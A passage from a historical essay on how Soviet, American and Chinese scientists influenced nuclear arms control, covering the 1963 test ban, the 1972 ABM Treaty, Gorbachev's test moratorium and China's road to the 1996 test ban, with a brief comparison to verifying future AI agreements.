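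Accounts differ on when Adamsky wrote his memorandum. The biography on sakharov.space dates it to the spring of 1963, a few months at most before Khrushchev's announcement. But in a 1974 autobiographical sketch, Sakharov recalled taking the idea in 1962 to Slavsky, who was staying at a government sanatorium with a deputy foreign minister. If Sakharov's date is right, Khrushchev may have had the advice for about a year before he acted on it, and something else must have prompted him. Nobody knows whether he read the memorandum. David Holloway, a historian of the Soviet bomb, warned in the Wilson Center bulletin that the scientists' memoirs are often vague about dates and inflate the writer's role.

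Later writers have given Sakharov a larger role than he claimed, but the evidence supports his more modest account much better. In 1974 he wrote only that his initiative might have helped, though in his memoirs he was proud of his contribution. The American Institute of Physics credits him with convincing the leadership to accept the American proposal. Another chapter on sakharov.space goes further and claims that a breakthrough became possible only after he had convinced Khrushchev.

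The Pugwash scientists also claimed influence. In a set of lecture slides, *Transnational Nuclear Arms Control during the Cold War* (2023), Evangelista quotes a draft report that he found in the papers of Mikhail Millionshchikov. In the report, meant for the leaders of the Academy in September 1972, Millionshchikov listed the test ban among the treaties that had grown out of Pugwash proposals. The claim is more credible than a speech would be because it was not written for foreigners, but as the Soviet group's leader he had every reason to credit Pugwash with as many treaties as possible. The treaty did not include the most specific Pugwash proposal of 1962, the black boxes, because it did not ban underground tests and so did not need them.

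Later recollections can also be wrong about who was involved. In Project Save the World's *When Soviet and American Scientists Worked Together* (2021), the physicist Roald Sagdeev recalled that Sakharov's and Frank von Hippel's warnings about fallout had practically created the test ban negotiations. Von Hippel, who was in the conversation, corrected him, saying that Sakharov's American counterpart was Linus Pauling.

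### Why Khrushchev signed in 1963

Public anger about fallout, the most familiar explanation, explains why the treaty covered the atmosphere but not why Khrushchev agreed to it when he did. The anger mattered to Kennedy, whose voters worried about radioactive strontium in their children's milk, but Soviet citizens had no way to protest. Khrushchev had known about the fallout since at least 1958, when he approved Sakharov's articles, yet he ordered well over a hundred tests in 1961 and 1962. Foreign protest had already given him a reason to want credit for a ban for years before he signed one.

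The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 could explain the timing of Khrushchev's winter offer. His December letter opened with the crisis and called a test ban a far simpler question. British officials already believed in November that he had softened on outside inspection, according to a press report in Papers Past. By 28 December the Soviet ambassador and the American diplomat Averell Harriman were discussing Khrushchev's acceptance of inspection in principle, according to the list of documents in the Office of the Historian's *December 1962*. The crisis does not explain why he waited until July 1963 to accept a partial ban, which he could have had the previous November.

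The break with China better explains why Khrushchev accepted the treaty in July 1963. For years he had tried to keep Beijing in the alliance, and a treaty with Washington would have offended it. In June 1963 the Chinese party published a long attack on Soviet policy. A Chinese delegation arrived in Moscow on 5 July for talks that soon collapsed, while the test-ban talks with Western negotiators in the same city went well. By then a treaty could do little further damage to his relations with Beijing. If Khrushchev also hoped to stop the Chinese bomb, the treaty was poorly suited to that aim, because China refused to sign it and tested a bomb in the atmosphere in October 1964. When Harriman raised the Chinese programme with him in Moscow, Khrushchev was unwilling to discuss joint action.

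Khrushchev also had a military reason to sign the treaty. The tests of 1961 and 1962 had given his designers a great deal of data, and the treaty let them keep testing underground. Both superpowers carried out more tests after 1963 than before. The treaty was still a real restraint, because the Soviet Union gave up all further tests in the air, including very large ones, although it did so when it needed them least.

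Cuba and China therefore best explain the treaty's timing. The scientists had more influence on its content. They had studied for years what instruments could detect, and by 1963 people on both sides knew that a ban in three environments would work without inspectors. As a result, when Khrushchev wanted an agreement, he could sign one within a few weeks.

### How the three views fare

Evangelista counts restraints on testing among the successes and partial successes of the scientists' movement. Khrushchev's speech of 2 July 1963, which reversed a policy of several years, is a good example of what Evangelista means by a strong state. But the earlier refusals show that access to the leader was not enough. Kurchatov and Sakharov were as close to Khrushchev as scientists could get, and they failed in 1958, 1961 and 1962. These failures are consistent with Evangelista's argument, which also requires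 a receptive leader and a window of opportunity. The second test of 1962 is more of a problem for it, because concentrated power had strengthened the minister who wanted to test as well as Khrushchev, who might have stopped him. That minister, Slavsky, ran the weapons complex and hurried the test through before Sakharov's appeal could have any effect.

The view that leaders decide for their own reasons explains the 1950s very well. Molotov used the physicists against Eisenhower's plan, and Khrushchev used Sakharov against American tests. When the same scientists asked the state to give something up, they were refused, and Sakharov was also lectured. The winter of 1962–63 is harder to explain this way. If Khrushchev had wanted only publicity, he could have gone on calling for general disarmament. Instead, he offered to let foreign instruments and inspectors into the Soviet Union. He took the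 idea for the instruments from a scientists' meeting, or at least tried it out there, and he was embarrassed in front of his colleagues when the deal fell through.

The 1963 treaty is useful evidence for people who think AI is too different from the bomb to compare the two. Three governments owned all the weapons it covered, and each could check the others from outside by sampling the air. A foreign government can photograph a large data centre from a satellite, but it cannot learn from the pictures what model a company is training there. An AI agreement would probably need something closer to the inspections that negotiators of a wider test ban could not agree on. However, some people who make this argument assume that a Soviet leader's orders settled everything, which does not fit the second test of September 1962.

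## Missile defence and the Soviet test moratorium, 1964 to 1987

The 1963 treaty limited where the superpowers could test warheads, but it did not restrict the missiles that carried them or the defences that both sides were designing to shoot those missiles down. Soviet leaders saw nothing wrong with such defences. Their country had lost more than twenty million people in the Second World War, and a rocket that could only destroy other rockets seemed harmless. Some American scientists had come to think missile defences were dangerous, and from 1964 they tried to persuade their Soviet colleagues of this.

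### Why a defence can lead to more missiles

Suppose country A relies on 100 warheads to deter country B, and B builds a defence that stops half of the warheads fired at it. Only 50 of A's warheads would now get through, so A doubles its force to 200 so that 100 would get through again. Both countries have spent money, and B is as exposed as before.

The same calculation works for any defence. If A wants N warheads to arrive and the defence stops a fraction p of them, A needs N/(1 − p). If A wants 100 to arrive and the defence stops nine in ten, A would build 1,000. The American scientists expected A to win this race, because extra warheads and decoys cost less than the interceptors B would need to stop them.

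Planners also have to order weapons years before they know how well the other side's defence works, so they tend to assume that it works well. Suppose A responds to B's defence by doubling its force from 100 warheads to 200. If the defence stops only one in ten, 180 arrive instead of the original 100, and building the defence would have made B less safe.

A second argument was that missile defences could give each country a reason to strike first in a crisis. Suppose that both countries have 200 warheads and a defence that stops half of those fired at it. If A attacks B's cities first, 100 warheads arrive. If B attacks A's missiles first, 100 of its warheads get through, and if each destroys one of A's, A has 100 left to fire back. B's defence stops 50 of those. B therefore suffers 50 explosions if it strikes first and 100 if it waits, and the same is true for A.

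This second argument would have sounded strange in Moscow. In *The Pugwash Conferences and the Anti-Ballistic Missile*, a case study of unofficial diplomacy, Rani points out that the Soviet military still wanted to be able to strike first if it saw an American attack coming. Soviet generals therefore had little reason to object to a weapon that rewarded striking first.

### From Udaipur to Doty's study group

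At a Pugwash conference in Udaipur, India, early in 1964, Jack Ruina, an electrical engineer who had run the Pentagon's advanced research agency, argued for a ban on missile defences. The Soviet participants rejected the idea. Millionshchikov later recalled that they had not even thought it necessary to analyse the proposal, according to the National Security Archive's *U.S.-Soviet Discussions*, an American record of a December 1967 meeting.

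Rani, who checks the evidence in Evangelista's book step by step, thinks it highly likely that the Americans then changed some Soviet minds. The best evidence is that two Americans who met Millionshchikov before and after a series of informal meetings in 1964 thought he had become much more sympathetic.

The smaller meetings probably achieved more than the conferences. Paul Doty, a Harvard biochemist who had served on the president's science advisory committee, led the American side of a joint group usually called the Soviet-American Disarmament Study, and Millionshchikov led the Soviet side. Members could spend days on a single subject and speak without having to agree on a public statement.

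The meetings were not completely private. Richard Garwin, an American physicist who attended later ones, recalled in Peace Magazine's *How They Ended an Arms Race* (2025) that the Russians sometimes all left the room. Velikhov assured the Americans that no word would be missed, which they took to mean that someone was recording them.

In 1989 Frank von Hippel, a Princeton physicist, wrote in Physics Today's *Arms Control Physics* that the group's Soviet members, Artsimovich and Millionshchikov, had helped persuade their government to accept limits on missile defence. He believed they had thereby contributed to the 1972 treaty. Von Hippel had worked closely with Soviet scientists, but only from 1983. The record of what the two men said in December 1967 gives less support to this view.

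### What the academicians said in Moscow

In September 1967 the American government announced a "thin" missile defence, too small to stop a Soviet attack but perhaps good enough against China. Doty's group met in Moscow from 28 to 30 December. The Americans came as private citizens. According to the National Security Archive's *Notes from Washington Meeting* (1967), American officials had told them beforehand that the most useful result would be to get the Soviets into official talks.

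The Soviet side was even less private. The National Security Archive's *Participants in the December 1967 SADS conference in Moscow* identifies the observers in the back row, who included a general from the General Staff, a first deputy defence minister, a deputy chairman of the Military-Industrial Commission and a KGB colonel. Aleksandr Shchukin, a radio engineer and another of the commission's deputy chiefs, sat at the table as an academician. With these officials present, the scientists hardly needed to relay the American argument to the defence establishment.

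Millionshchikov's position had shifted somewhat since Udaipur. He himself added to the agenda "ways of reducing" missile defences and keeping them thin. But he insisted that limits on defences had to come with limits on offensive missiles, and he was pleased that the Americans now agreed. He thought it too early to take the matter to his government. He said that a Soviet leader would examine him like a student if he recommended it, and that he did not like to face questions he could not answer.

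Artsimovich was curt about missile defence. Doty asked whether missile defences created so much uncertainty that neither side would dare to cut its missiles, and added that the people who first built the defences should have thought of that. Artsimovich replied that the Soviets did not distinguish between thin and thick defences, and that perhaps the people who had introduced the distinction should have thought about it. He spoke more passionately about Soviet scientists' need for American computers. Jerome Wiesner, Kennedy's former science adviser, answered that a missile defence needed advanced computers too.

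Pyotr Kapitsa mostly asked questions. He asked whether Washington would sign such an agreement when it had refused to sign the convention against chemical warfare, and why Americans worried about mobile Soviet missiles after praising their own missile submarines for years. He also complained about American rockets at foreign bases, and the Americans told him there were none. His main contribution on missile defence was to suggest the name "mini-system" for a defence that would work only against small nuclear powers.

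None of the three presented the American argument as his own. Shchukin openly opposed it, calling defence perfectly moral and saying that a defence thin enough to leave the balance unchanged would be a cobweb. The academicians may have spoken more freely elsewhere, with fewer generals present. Rani reports that at another conference in 1967 a leading Soviet scientist argued for limits while a military official in his delegation argued against them, and that political leaders noticed the disagreement.

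The Americans had evidence that the arms race in the example had already begun. George Rathjens, a defence analyst, told the meeting that the United States was putting several warheads on each missile in response to Soviet defences. He also asked about the "Tallinn line", a Soviet system that might have been a defence against bombers, missiles or both. He said that without an explanation Washington would probably assume both, though the system turned out to be a defence against aircraft.

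Millionshchikov, Artsimovich and Kapitsa all belonged to the Academy's governing presidium and could report through it. The Academy's president, Mstislav Keldysh, gave the group lunch on the last day. He had helped to design the Soviet missile and space programmes, and the leaders respected him. Rani notes that an Academy president argued at a key meeting on offensive forces that the country should concentrate on deterrence. Kapitsa could also write to the leader directly, as he had done since the 1930s.

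The meeting ended with a list of questions for further study. The first was whether the two sides could find acceptable limits on missile defence.

### From Glassboro to the 1972 treaty

Soviet leaders had been more flexible in private than in public. On 18 March 1966, Moscow instructed its ambassador in Washington to ask about limiting missile defence and offensive missiles as a package, according to a Soviet diplomat's memoir, *On Libya, Antimissile Defense, as Well as Other Autobiographical Events* (Timerbaev, 2023). The American disarmament chief showed little enthusiasm.

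In June 1967 the Soviet prime minister, Alexei Kosygin, met President Lyndon Johnson and his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, in Glassboro, New Jersey. McNamara gave Kosygin much the same argument that Ruina had given the scientists. Kosygin rejected it, arguing that missile defence saved lives.

The 1966 instruction came two years after Udaipur, so Pugwash may have helped to inspire it. But the date also means that Millionshchikov was asking for his government's existing package when he met Doty's group in December 1967. The Americans had moved to the Soviet scientists' position on this point, which had not changed.

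Moscow agreed to talks a year after Glassboro. On 24 June 1968 the Senate voted to pay for the thin American missile defence, and three days later the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, announced that his government was ready to discuss both offensive and defensive missiles. The timing suggests that American construction plans influenced Moscow more than American arguments did. While only the Soviet Union was building a defence, a ban would have restrained only the Soviet side. Now it could also stop the Americans, who had better electronics.

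Moscow's own missile defence was meanwhile a disappointment. According to Unredacted's *Declassified SAC History Indicates Massive Nuclear Strikes Planned Against Soviet Anti-Missile Sites* (2017), Spurgeon Keeny, a White House official, wrote in May 1966 that a very small number of missiles with decoys could probably overwhelm it. Its builders had designed it to stop only six or seven incoming missiles, while the United States had more than a thousand.

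Official negotiations began in November 1969, and Brezhnev and President Richard Nixon signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in May 1972. Each country could defend its capital and one field of missile silos, with no more than 100 interceptors at each. Two years later the two countries reduced this to one site each. The treaty also banned developing defences based at sea, in the air or in space.

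Each government had its own reasons to sign the ABM Treaty. Burr (2001) writes in *The Secret History of The ABM Treaty, 1969-1972*, a National Security Archive document collection, that Nixon's senior officials valued the treaty as a check on the Soviet nuclear threat. The Soviet Union could keep the defence it had already built. In its *Special SALT Briefing Notes* (1972), Kissinger's office anticipated the complaint that the Moscow site would be of some use against China, Britain and France, while Americans would get a "useless Washington defense that no one wants".

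Under the treaty, the Soviet government gave up the option of defending the whole country against missiles. How large a concession this was depends on what the leaders believed around 1970. Evangelista thinks they still had some misplaced hope in the technology. If so, only the scientists' warnings about the arms race gave them a strong enough reason to abandon it. Alternatively, their advisers may all have lost faith in missile defence, in which case the leaders gave up little and gained a popular agreement with Washington. Rani considers the two explanations equally likely. American officials also made the scientists' argument directly to Soviet leaders, so its appearance in Soviet speeches does not show where the leaders learned it.

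Historians of Pugwash are similarly cautious. Kraft, Nehring and Sachse (2018), in *The Pugwash Conferences and the Global Cold War*, argue that the conferences influenced policy indirectly, but treat direct influence only as a possibility. Kubbig (1998) used previously neglected sources on Pugwash and the study group, and found that the meetings were historically important but had limits.

The record of the 1967 meeting supports this caution. Two participants later negotiated with each other's governments. Henry Kissinger had attended as a Harvard professor and talked mostly about Vietnam. Shchukin, who had defended missile defence but called thin defences a cobweb, joined the Soviet delegation and helped to work out the treaty's limits on radars. If the American argument changed Soviet policy, it may have done so through him.

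### Millionshchikov's list

In his draft report of September 1972, which Evangelista found, Millionshchikov listed six agreements that he believed had resulted from Pugwash proposals. He made a milder claim in the text, writing that governments had examined several of the proposals and used them in working out treaties. He thought the meetings were valuable because experts on the problems could unofficially inform the officials who dealt with them.

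| Agreement | What the scientists contributed | What the Soviet Union gave up |
|---|---|---|
| Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1963 | Years of work on detecting tests, though Western governments proposed the partial ban | Tests in the air, in space and under water |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | Doty's group discussed the inspection dispute, but governments already had a draft | Very little, since Moscow did not want to share its weapons |
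| Seabed Treaty, 1971 | No distinctive proposal | Nuclear weapons on the ocean floor, where it had no known plan to put them |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | A Pugwash group studied inspections, which the treaty does not include | Nothing in practice, because it secretly broke the ban |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, 1972 | The argument that defences drive an arms race | A defence of the whole country |
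| SALT I agreement on offensive missiles, 1972 | Early discussion of freezing the number of launchers | Launchers beyond those it had or was already building |

At the Moscow meeting in 1967, Millionshchikov's colleague Aleksandr Vinogradov, a geochemist, complained that governments had not carried out a single Pugwash proposal. Of the six agreements, only the 1963 test ban existed at the time. Vinogradov did not count it, because Pugwash had wanted a complete ban, but Millionshchikov did count it less than five years later.

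The missile defence treaty is the strongest evidence on the list that scientists influenced Soviet leaders. It is the only case in which the scientists' specific argument contradicted the leaders' earlier public statements and the leaders later signed a treaty consistent with that argument.

Memories of Millionshchikov also need checking. In Russian Peace and Democracy's *Joseph Rotblat (Pugwash), 1994* (1994), Rotblat called him a very powerful figure and said he had died in 1982, but Millionshchikov died in 1973, a year after the treaty. Rotblat could still be right about his power despite getting the date wrong.

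### Star Wars and the Committee of Soviet Scientists

On 23 March 1983 Reagan asked American scientists for a defence that would make nuclear missiles "impotent and obsolete". The programme was officially called the Strategic Defense Initiative, but critics named it Star Wars.

Velikhov had already studied a Soviet version. Vladimir Chelomei, a leading missile designer, had tried to persuade Brezhnev to build a fleet of orbiting interceptors. In Spencer's *Interview of Yevgeny Velikhov at Kurchatov Institute, Moscow Oct. 14, 1997*, Velikhov recalled that his review found flaws in the plan and that the work stopped in 1979. Von Hippel, Cochran and colleagues (2025), in *An appreciation*, dated the review to around 1980 and wrote that it rejected the system as too costly and vulnerable. If these accounts are right, a scientist helped to stop a Soviet weapon before Gorbachev came to power. But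 the leadership had asked for his opinion, and the weapon's designers had not yet built anything.

Velikhov (1989), in *Science and Scientists for a Nuclear-Weapon-Free World*, made the broader claim that Soviet scientists had persuaded their leaders to play down missile defence during the 1970s and 1980s. He also took some credit for the August 1983 promise by Yuri Andropov, Brezhnev's successor, to stop testing anti-satellite weapons. He said he had discussed the idea with Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev of the General Staff. The Soviet Union had a working anti-satellite weapon, so it gave up tests it could have carried out. The United States made no matching promise, although Congress later cut off money for American tests.

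After Reagan's speech, Velikhov's new Committee of Soviet Scientists wrote to the Federation of American Scientists. The committee recalled that American physicists had convinced senior Soviet physicists in the late 1960s that missile defence was futile and would stimulate an arms race, and asked whether the Americans had changed their minds. Jeremy Stone, the federation's director, answered that they had not (von Hippel 2013, *Gorbachev's unofficial arms-control advisers*). The letter is Soviet testimony that the earlier meetings had worked, but the committee wanted American allies, which gave it another reason to say so.

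In 1984 two of Velikhov's deputies, the plasma physicist Roald Sagdeev and the military analyst Andrei Kokoshin, led a study of how to respond to Star Wars. They recommended against building a Soviet shield, because decoys and other countermeasures could defeat the American one more cheaply and its huge laser stations in orbit would be easy targets. They called this an "asymmetric response", and it applied the argument of 1964 from the attacker's side.

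Velikhov's influence grew in December 1984, when the Central Committee invited him to accompany Gorbachev to Britain. Gorbachev became party leader the following March. Von Hippel and colleagues wrote in 2026 that Velikhov became a close adviser in the weeks after the trip. The starting point is a little uncertain, because von Hippel wrote in 2013 that Velikhov already belonged to Gorbachev's circle in 1983 and 1984, and the 2025 appreciation describes the two as friends from their student days. Velikhov said he had advised the leadership on arms control since Brezhnev's time.

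Gorbachev adopted much of what the committee proposed. In September 1985 he called missile defence "sheer fantasy" in an interview with *Time*. He later said that a tenth of what the Americans were spending would pay for a system to defeat theirs. Von Hippel reports that most of the Soviet programmes in this field wound down over the next two years. Some continued longer than this suggests, since the Soviet Union launched a test platform for a space laser in May 1987, though it failed to reach orbit.

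Saving money was an obvious reason to choose the cheap response to Star Wars, so the decision does not show that the scientists overcame any resistance. But it is evidence against the claim that Star Wars bankrupted the Soviet Union, which Velikhov called "complete nonsense" because the Soviet response had cost so little.

At the end of 1983 the defence minister, Dmitry Ustinov, asked Velikhov to chair a group on Reagan's missile defence plan. Its report, still secret in 1997, described the weaknesses of lasers and other beam weapons. Velikhov said that officials in the Central Committee and the defence and foreign ministries remained convinced that the Americans would build the system anyway, and pressed this view on Gorbachev. "I was not strong enough to counteract it," he told Spencer. This admission is more credible than most of the claims of success because it does not flatter him.

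### The test moratorium and the American seismographs

On 30 July 1985 Gorbachev announced that the Soviet Union would stop all nuclear tests on 6 August, the fortieth anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima. The moratorium would last until the end of the year, or longer if the Americans joined. They refused, but Gorbachev extended it through 1986.

Reagan's officials objected that the Soviets had stopped only after deploying a new generation of warheads, while the United States still had to test a laser powered by a nuclear explosion and warheads for two new missiles. They also argued that nobody could check whether the Soviets had stopped. The first objection may have been partly right, as the same objection was about Khrushchev's halt in 1958. But Gorbachev's halt lasted more than eighteen months, and the Soviet military had to forgo underground tests that the 1963 treaty allowed.

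Velikhov's part in opening the test site to foreigners is much better documented than any part in proposing the moratorium. He did not claim in his interview to have proposed it, and his American colleagues do not credit him with it.

In October 1985, at a conference in Copenhagen, Velikhov suggested to von Hippel that a private organisation could monitor the Soviet test site if the American government would not. Thomas Cochran, a physicist at the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, was already promoting a similar plan. Von Hippel said in 2025 that Velikhov might have thought of the idea independently or heard of Cochran's proposal from Kokoshin. The Academy and the American group signed an agreement after a workshop in Moscow in May 1986. The American seismologists arrived in Kazakhstan on 9 July and set up the first of three stations about 200 kilometres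 from the Semipalatinsk test site.

The instruments recorded vibrations at higher frequencies than seismologists normally used for earthquakes, where explosions are easier to recognise. Von Hippel showed Gorbachev a 1979 recording from Norway in which a distant earthquake filled the lower frequencies, but a half-kiloton explosion in Kazakhstan stood out clearly in the higher band. In 2013 he described this explosion as chemical, while in a 2026 account he and his colleagues called it a small nuclear test. Either way, the recording showed that an earthquake could not easily hide a test.

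Work at the two countries' test sites also helped to explain an old accusation by Washington that Moscow had exceeded the 150-kiloton limit on underground tests. Velikhov said that the hard rock of Kazakhstan weakened a seismic signal only half as much as the softer ground in Nevada, so a Soviet explosion looked bigger than an American one of the same size.

Many members of the Politburo disliked the one-sided openness. Velikhov gave two different accounts of their meeting. He told von Hippel that Gorbachev asked him afterwards whether the project should go ahead, and that he replied, "Sorry boss, they are already here!" In 1997 he recalled that he had put the question to Gorbachev, who made no final decision but told him to "follow the discussion", and Velikhov carried on with the project. He also said that defence officials had called a station 300 kilometres from the site high treason.

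In both versions, the Americans were in Kazakhstan before the Politburo had agreed, and Gorbachev declined to send them home. A scientist had presented the leadership with a fait accompli, which he could do only because Gorbachev wanted to protect him. This fits well with Evangelista's argument about a receptive leader. The state gave up some of its secrecy around a nuclear test site, although the stations had no Soviet explosions to record during the moratorium.

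The stations had more effect on Congress than on the Reagan administration's policy. In August 1986 the House of Representatives voted for a one-year halt to American tests above one kiloton, provided the Soviet Union continued its own moratorium. The administration resisted, and the United States went on testing until September 1992. The Soviet Union resumed testing on 26 February 1987. The moratorium did restrain Soviet testing, but Soviet scientists could not make it last while the United States refused to join.

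### Sakharov's advice in February 1987

At the Reykjavik summit in October 1986, Reagan and Gorbachev came close to agreeing on deep cuts in nuclear weapons. Gorbachev insisted that Reagan first promise to keep Star Wars within the 1972 treaty for ten years. Reagan refused, and they left without an agreement.

Two months later Gorbachev allowed Sakharov to return from nearly seven years of exile in Gorky. On 11 February 1987 Stone and von Hippel visited him in his Moscow apartment. Stone suggested that Sakharov advise Gorbachev to ignore Star Wars and pursue the cuts, and Sakharov said he had been thinking along the same lines. He made the case publicly at a scientists' forum that opened three days later. He argued that the American defence would never work well enough to matter, and called it a "Maginot Line in space", after the French fortifications that the German army had gone around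 in 1940. He concluded that Moscow should stop making the cuts depend on it.

On 26 February, the day Soviet tests resumed, the Politburo decided to separate medium-range missiles in Europe from the dispute. In *Sakharov, Gorbachev, and nuclear reductions*, von Hippel (2017) describes this as the leadership endorsing Sakharov's view less than two weeks after he made it public. Gorbachev wrote later that year that the forum had made a great impression on him and he had discussed it with the Politburo before the decision.

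The archives confirm that Sakharov's opinions reached Gorbachev. The KGB recorded the conversation in the apartment and sent Gorbachev a partial transcript, which became public in 1992. Somebody had underlined passages in it. The ones von Hippel describes are about the power and weight of warheads, the share of Soviet warheads on missiles in silos, and whether Sakharov might travel abroad, but none is about ignoring Star Wars.

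A memorandum from Alexander Yakovlev, one of Gorbachev's closest political advisers, is more closely tied to the decision. Yakovlev sent it to Gorbachev on 25 February and argued strongly for separating the two issues, mainly because of public opinion in Europe and the United States. It reached Gorbachev the day before the Politburo met and proposed what the Politburo then did.

Stone had already made this argument in Moscow in April 1985, when he told Soviet colleagues that disarmament would destroy American political support for Star Wars. Von Hippel and colleagues wrote in a 2025 appreciation that Velikhov and Sagdeev had also given Gorbachev this advice. Velikhov recalled discussing the link with Gorbachev, who at first favoured keeping the two issues separate. But when Spencer asked Velikhov whether he had advocated simply ignoring Star Wars, he said no.

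By February 1987, Gorbachev had more to lose by waiting. The Reykjavik summit had failed, and the Democrats, who were sceptical of Star Wars, had just won control of the Senate. Sakharov's public support gave the idea force and moral authority when Gorbachev needed a way out, but Yakovlev's memorandum and the politics in Washington might have been enough without him.

The decision led to a binding treaty, which Reagan and Gorbachev signed in December 1987. It eliminated about 2,700 missiles with ranges from 500 to 5,500 kilometres, more than two-thirds of them Soviet. However, the Politburo had accepted only part of Sakharov's advice. He wanted Moscow to drop the condition for all deep cuts, but it kept the condition for long-range missiles until September 1989. In July 1991, nineteen months after Sakharov's death, the two governments signed a treaty to reduce those missiles.

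## Chinese weapons scientists and the 1996 test ban

China carried out 45 nuclear tests between October 1964 and July 1996. It then stopped testing and signed a treaty that bans all nuclear explosions. Like Kurchatov and Sakharov, the scientists behind the tests had built the bomb for the state, but they served the same party that Yao and Xue advise today. From 1988 some of them met American physicists in private to discuss arms control, and two of the Americans later gave those talks some credit for China's change of policy. According to Chinese accounts, though, the weapons scientists spent those years asking their government for more tests.

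### Zhu Guangya and the first contacts

Zhu Guangya, a physicist with a doctorate from the University of Michigan, had been the chief technical organiser of the Chinese bomb project since the late 1950s. In 1963 Premier Zhou Enlai asked him to assess that year's partial test ban. Zhu's report was titled "The Ban on Nuclear Tests Is a Big Scam", according to the historian Zuoyue Wang's *Controlled Exchanges* (2019). Zhu argued that the superpowers had already done nearly all the tests they needed and could do the rest underground, while China had not yet exploded its first bomb. He recommended that China learn to test underground as well.

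American and Chinese physicists began to meet again after President Nixon's visit in 1972, at first to discuss ordinary physics. *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (Hecker, 2026) describes a dinner in Washington in January 1979 at which Harold Agnew, the director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, told a Chinese guest that he was interested in "defense science". The guest was Wang Ganchang, who had led the experimental work on the Chinese bomb and was later one of the four scientists who wrote to Deng Xiaoping about advanced technology. Agnew was soon invited to China, and he agreed to a second visit on condition that he could see the test site at Lop Nur. He walked through the tunnels and took home pieces of rock for Los Alamos to analyse, because American scientists wanted to know how the ground there carried seismic waves.

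Wolfgang Panofsky, who had directed a particle accelerator at Stanford, was an official adviser to the Chinese government on a collider in Beijing. He also chaired the arms control committee of the US National Academy of Sciences, which already held private talks with Soviet scientists. When the Americans first proposed similar talks to the Chinese Academy of Sciences, it replied that a civilian institution was not the right partner.

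### The meeting of 23 May 1988

Panofsky eventually got his meeting through the collider project. About 30 Chinese scientists and analysts came to the Institute of High Energy Physics in Beijing, and the only other American was a student who took notes. Zhou Guangzhao, the Chinese Academy's president and a former weapons physicist, chaired the meeting. Yu Min, the chief designer of the Chinese hydrogen bomb, and Cheng Kaijia, a chief architect of the tests, also attended. Panofsky had written in his diary that the list of names was "somewhat frightening".

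Zhu did not come, and neither did Zhou Peiyuan, the physicist who had attended the first Pugwash conference. Wang suggests that China may have divided the work between weapons insiders and scientists like Zhou Peiyuan, who publicly represented its interest in arms control.

Panofsky told the group that American scientists had helped persuade the Soviet Union to accept limits on missile defence. He pointed out that the resulting treaty was good for China, whose small arsenal could still deter an attack. His hosts wanted to know who paid for his committee and whether the government took its advice. He said he could not be certain it did. He also criticised American nuclear doctrine, but none of the Chinese speakers directly questioned any part of China's.

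In the discussion of testing, one Chinese participant said that China needed tests to check that its weapons were reliable, so it would prefer a quota of tests for each nuclear state over a complete ban. The American ambassador, Winston Lord, and his staff first heard of this proposal from Panofsky.

Zhou Guangzhao could not approve further talks himself. T. D. Lee, a Nobel laureate at Columbia University who had gone to the United States with Zhu in 1946, arranged for Panofsky and Zhu to have lunch the next day. Zhu spoke of "political sensitivity" and promised to do his best. He then obtained permission for the talks from the Central Military Commission.

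The first formal meeting took place in Beijing on 7 and 8 October 1988, with six Chinese participants. The participants discussed weapons in space, limits on testing, deep cuts in the superpowers' arsenals and nuclear weapons in Asia. Hu Side, who later ran the academy that designs China's warheads, said he saw little value in banning only tests above ten kilotons, because the fission bomb that sets off a hydrogen bomb usually has a smaller yield than that. Designers could therefore go on testing the most important part. He wanted the superpowers to cut their tests to between one and three a year.

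Hu recalled in 2012 that the group had reported to Zhu every night, and that Zhu had suggested what to ask and which opinions to express. When Panofsky offered him a summary at the closing banquet, Zhu seemed uninterested in the details, presumably because he already knew them. Unlike the Soviet officials who sat in the back row when Doty's group met in Moscow in 1967, Zhu stayed out of the room, but he had at least as much control over what his scientists said.

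### How the talks broke down

The Chinese government's violent suppression of the Tiananmen protests in June 1989 interrupted the talks, and meetings planned for the United States that year or the next apparently never took place. The talks resumed in Irvine, California, in October 1991, with Zhu leading the Chinese delegation. By then he had a formal organisation, the Chinese Scientists' Group on Arms Control. Its members were all government employees, and its sponsor was at first the defence science commission and later a nominally non-governmental peace association.

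The talks also helped start a programme in which American and Chinese weapons laboratories worked together on guarding and accounting for nuclear material. The programme ended in 1999, after a committee of the US Congress accused China of stealing American warhead designs. In *Assessing the Cost vs. Benefit Of U.S.-Chinese Scientific Cooperation*, Panofsky complained that the committee's Cox Report had not weighed the losses against the benefits of scientific exchange. The scientists' talks continued and produced a bilingual glossary of nuclear terms in 2008. But in 2017 the Chinese government was still demanding an American apology for the Cox Report before it would cooperate more broadly.

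### More tests before the ban

In 1986 Deng decided to end Chinese tests in the atmosphere, under international pressure and against the wishes of the people who ran the weapons programme. Wang writes that Zhu and his colleagues learned from this that foreign politics could suddenly change Chinese nuclear policy. They expected the United States, which had little left to learn from explosions, to push for a complete ban. That year they persuaded the government to speed up underground testing. When the Americans proposed a ban in 1992, Zhu and others persuaded the government to begin a second accelerated series.

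The scientists wanted to perfect a neutron bomb, which kills mainly by radiation, and to make warheads smaller. According to *China Has the Most to Gain from New Nuclear Tests* (Kulacki, 2025), existing Chinese warheads were too large and heavy for a new long-range missile that could travel by road.

On 5 October 1993, the same day it conducted a nuclear test, China promised to help conclude a test ban treaty no later than 1996. This gave its weapons laboratories a rough deadline for testing. Gill and Medeiros, in *Foreign and Domestic Influences on China's Arms Control and Nonproliferation Policies*, count six tests between June 1994 and July 1996, more than double the usual rate.

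Foreign pressure on China grew as other countries stopped testing. After a Chinese test in May 1995, Japan suspended its grant aid to China. Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Uzbekistan, which are close to Lop Nur, protested about the danger to health and the environment. After France finished its last test series in January 1996, China was the only country still testing.

People from the armed forces and the weapons laboratories argued that China was "not technically ready" to sign the test ban. They said the Americans could maintain their warheads with computers and laboratory experiments, and might one day build missile defences that could stop China's few missiles. The Foreign Ministry replied that China's reputation as a responsible power was at stake, and that a treaty would help keep the peace China needed for economic growth. Sha Zukang, the chief negotiator, presented this case to the military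 leadership. Gill and Medeiros conclude that China's leaders sided with the ministry over the military. They also think the leaders had probably decided in principle by 1993 to sign, so the later dispute may have been mostly about timing and terms.

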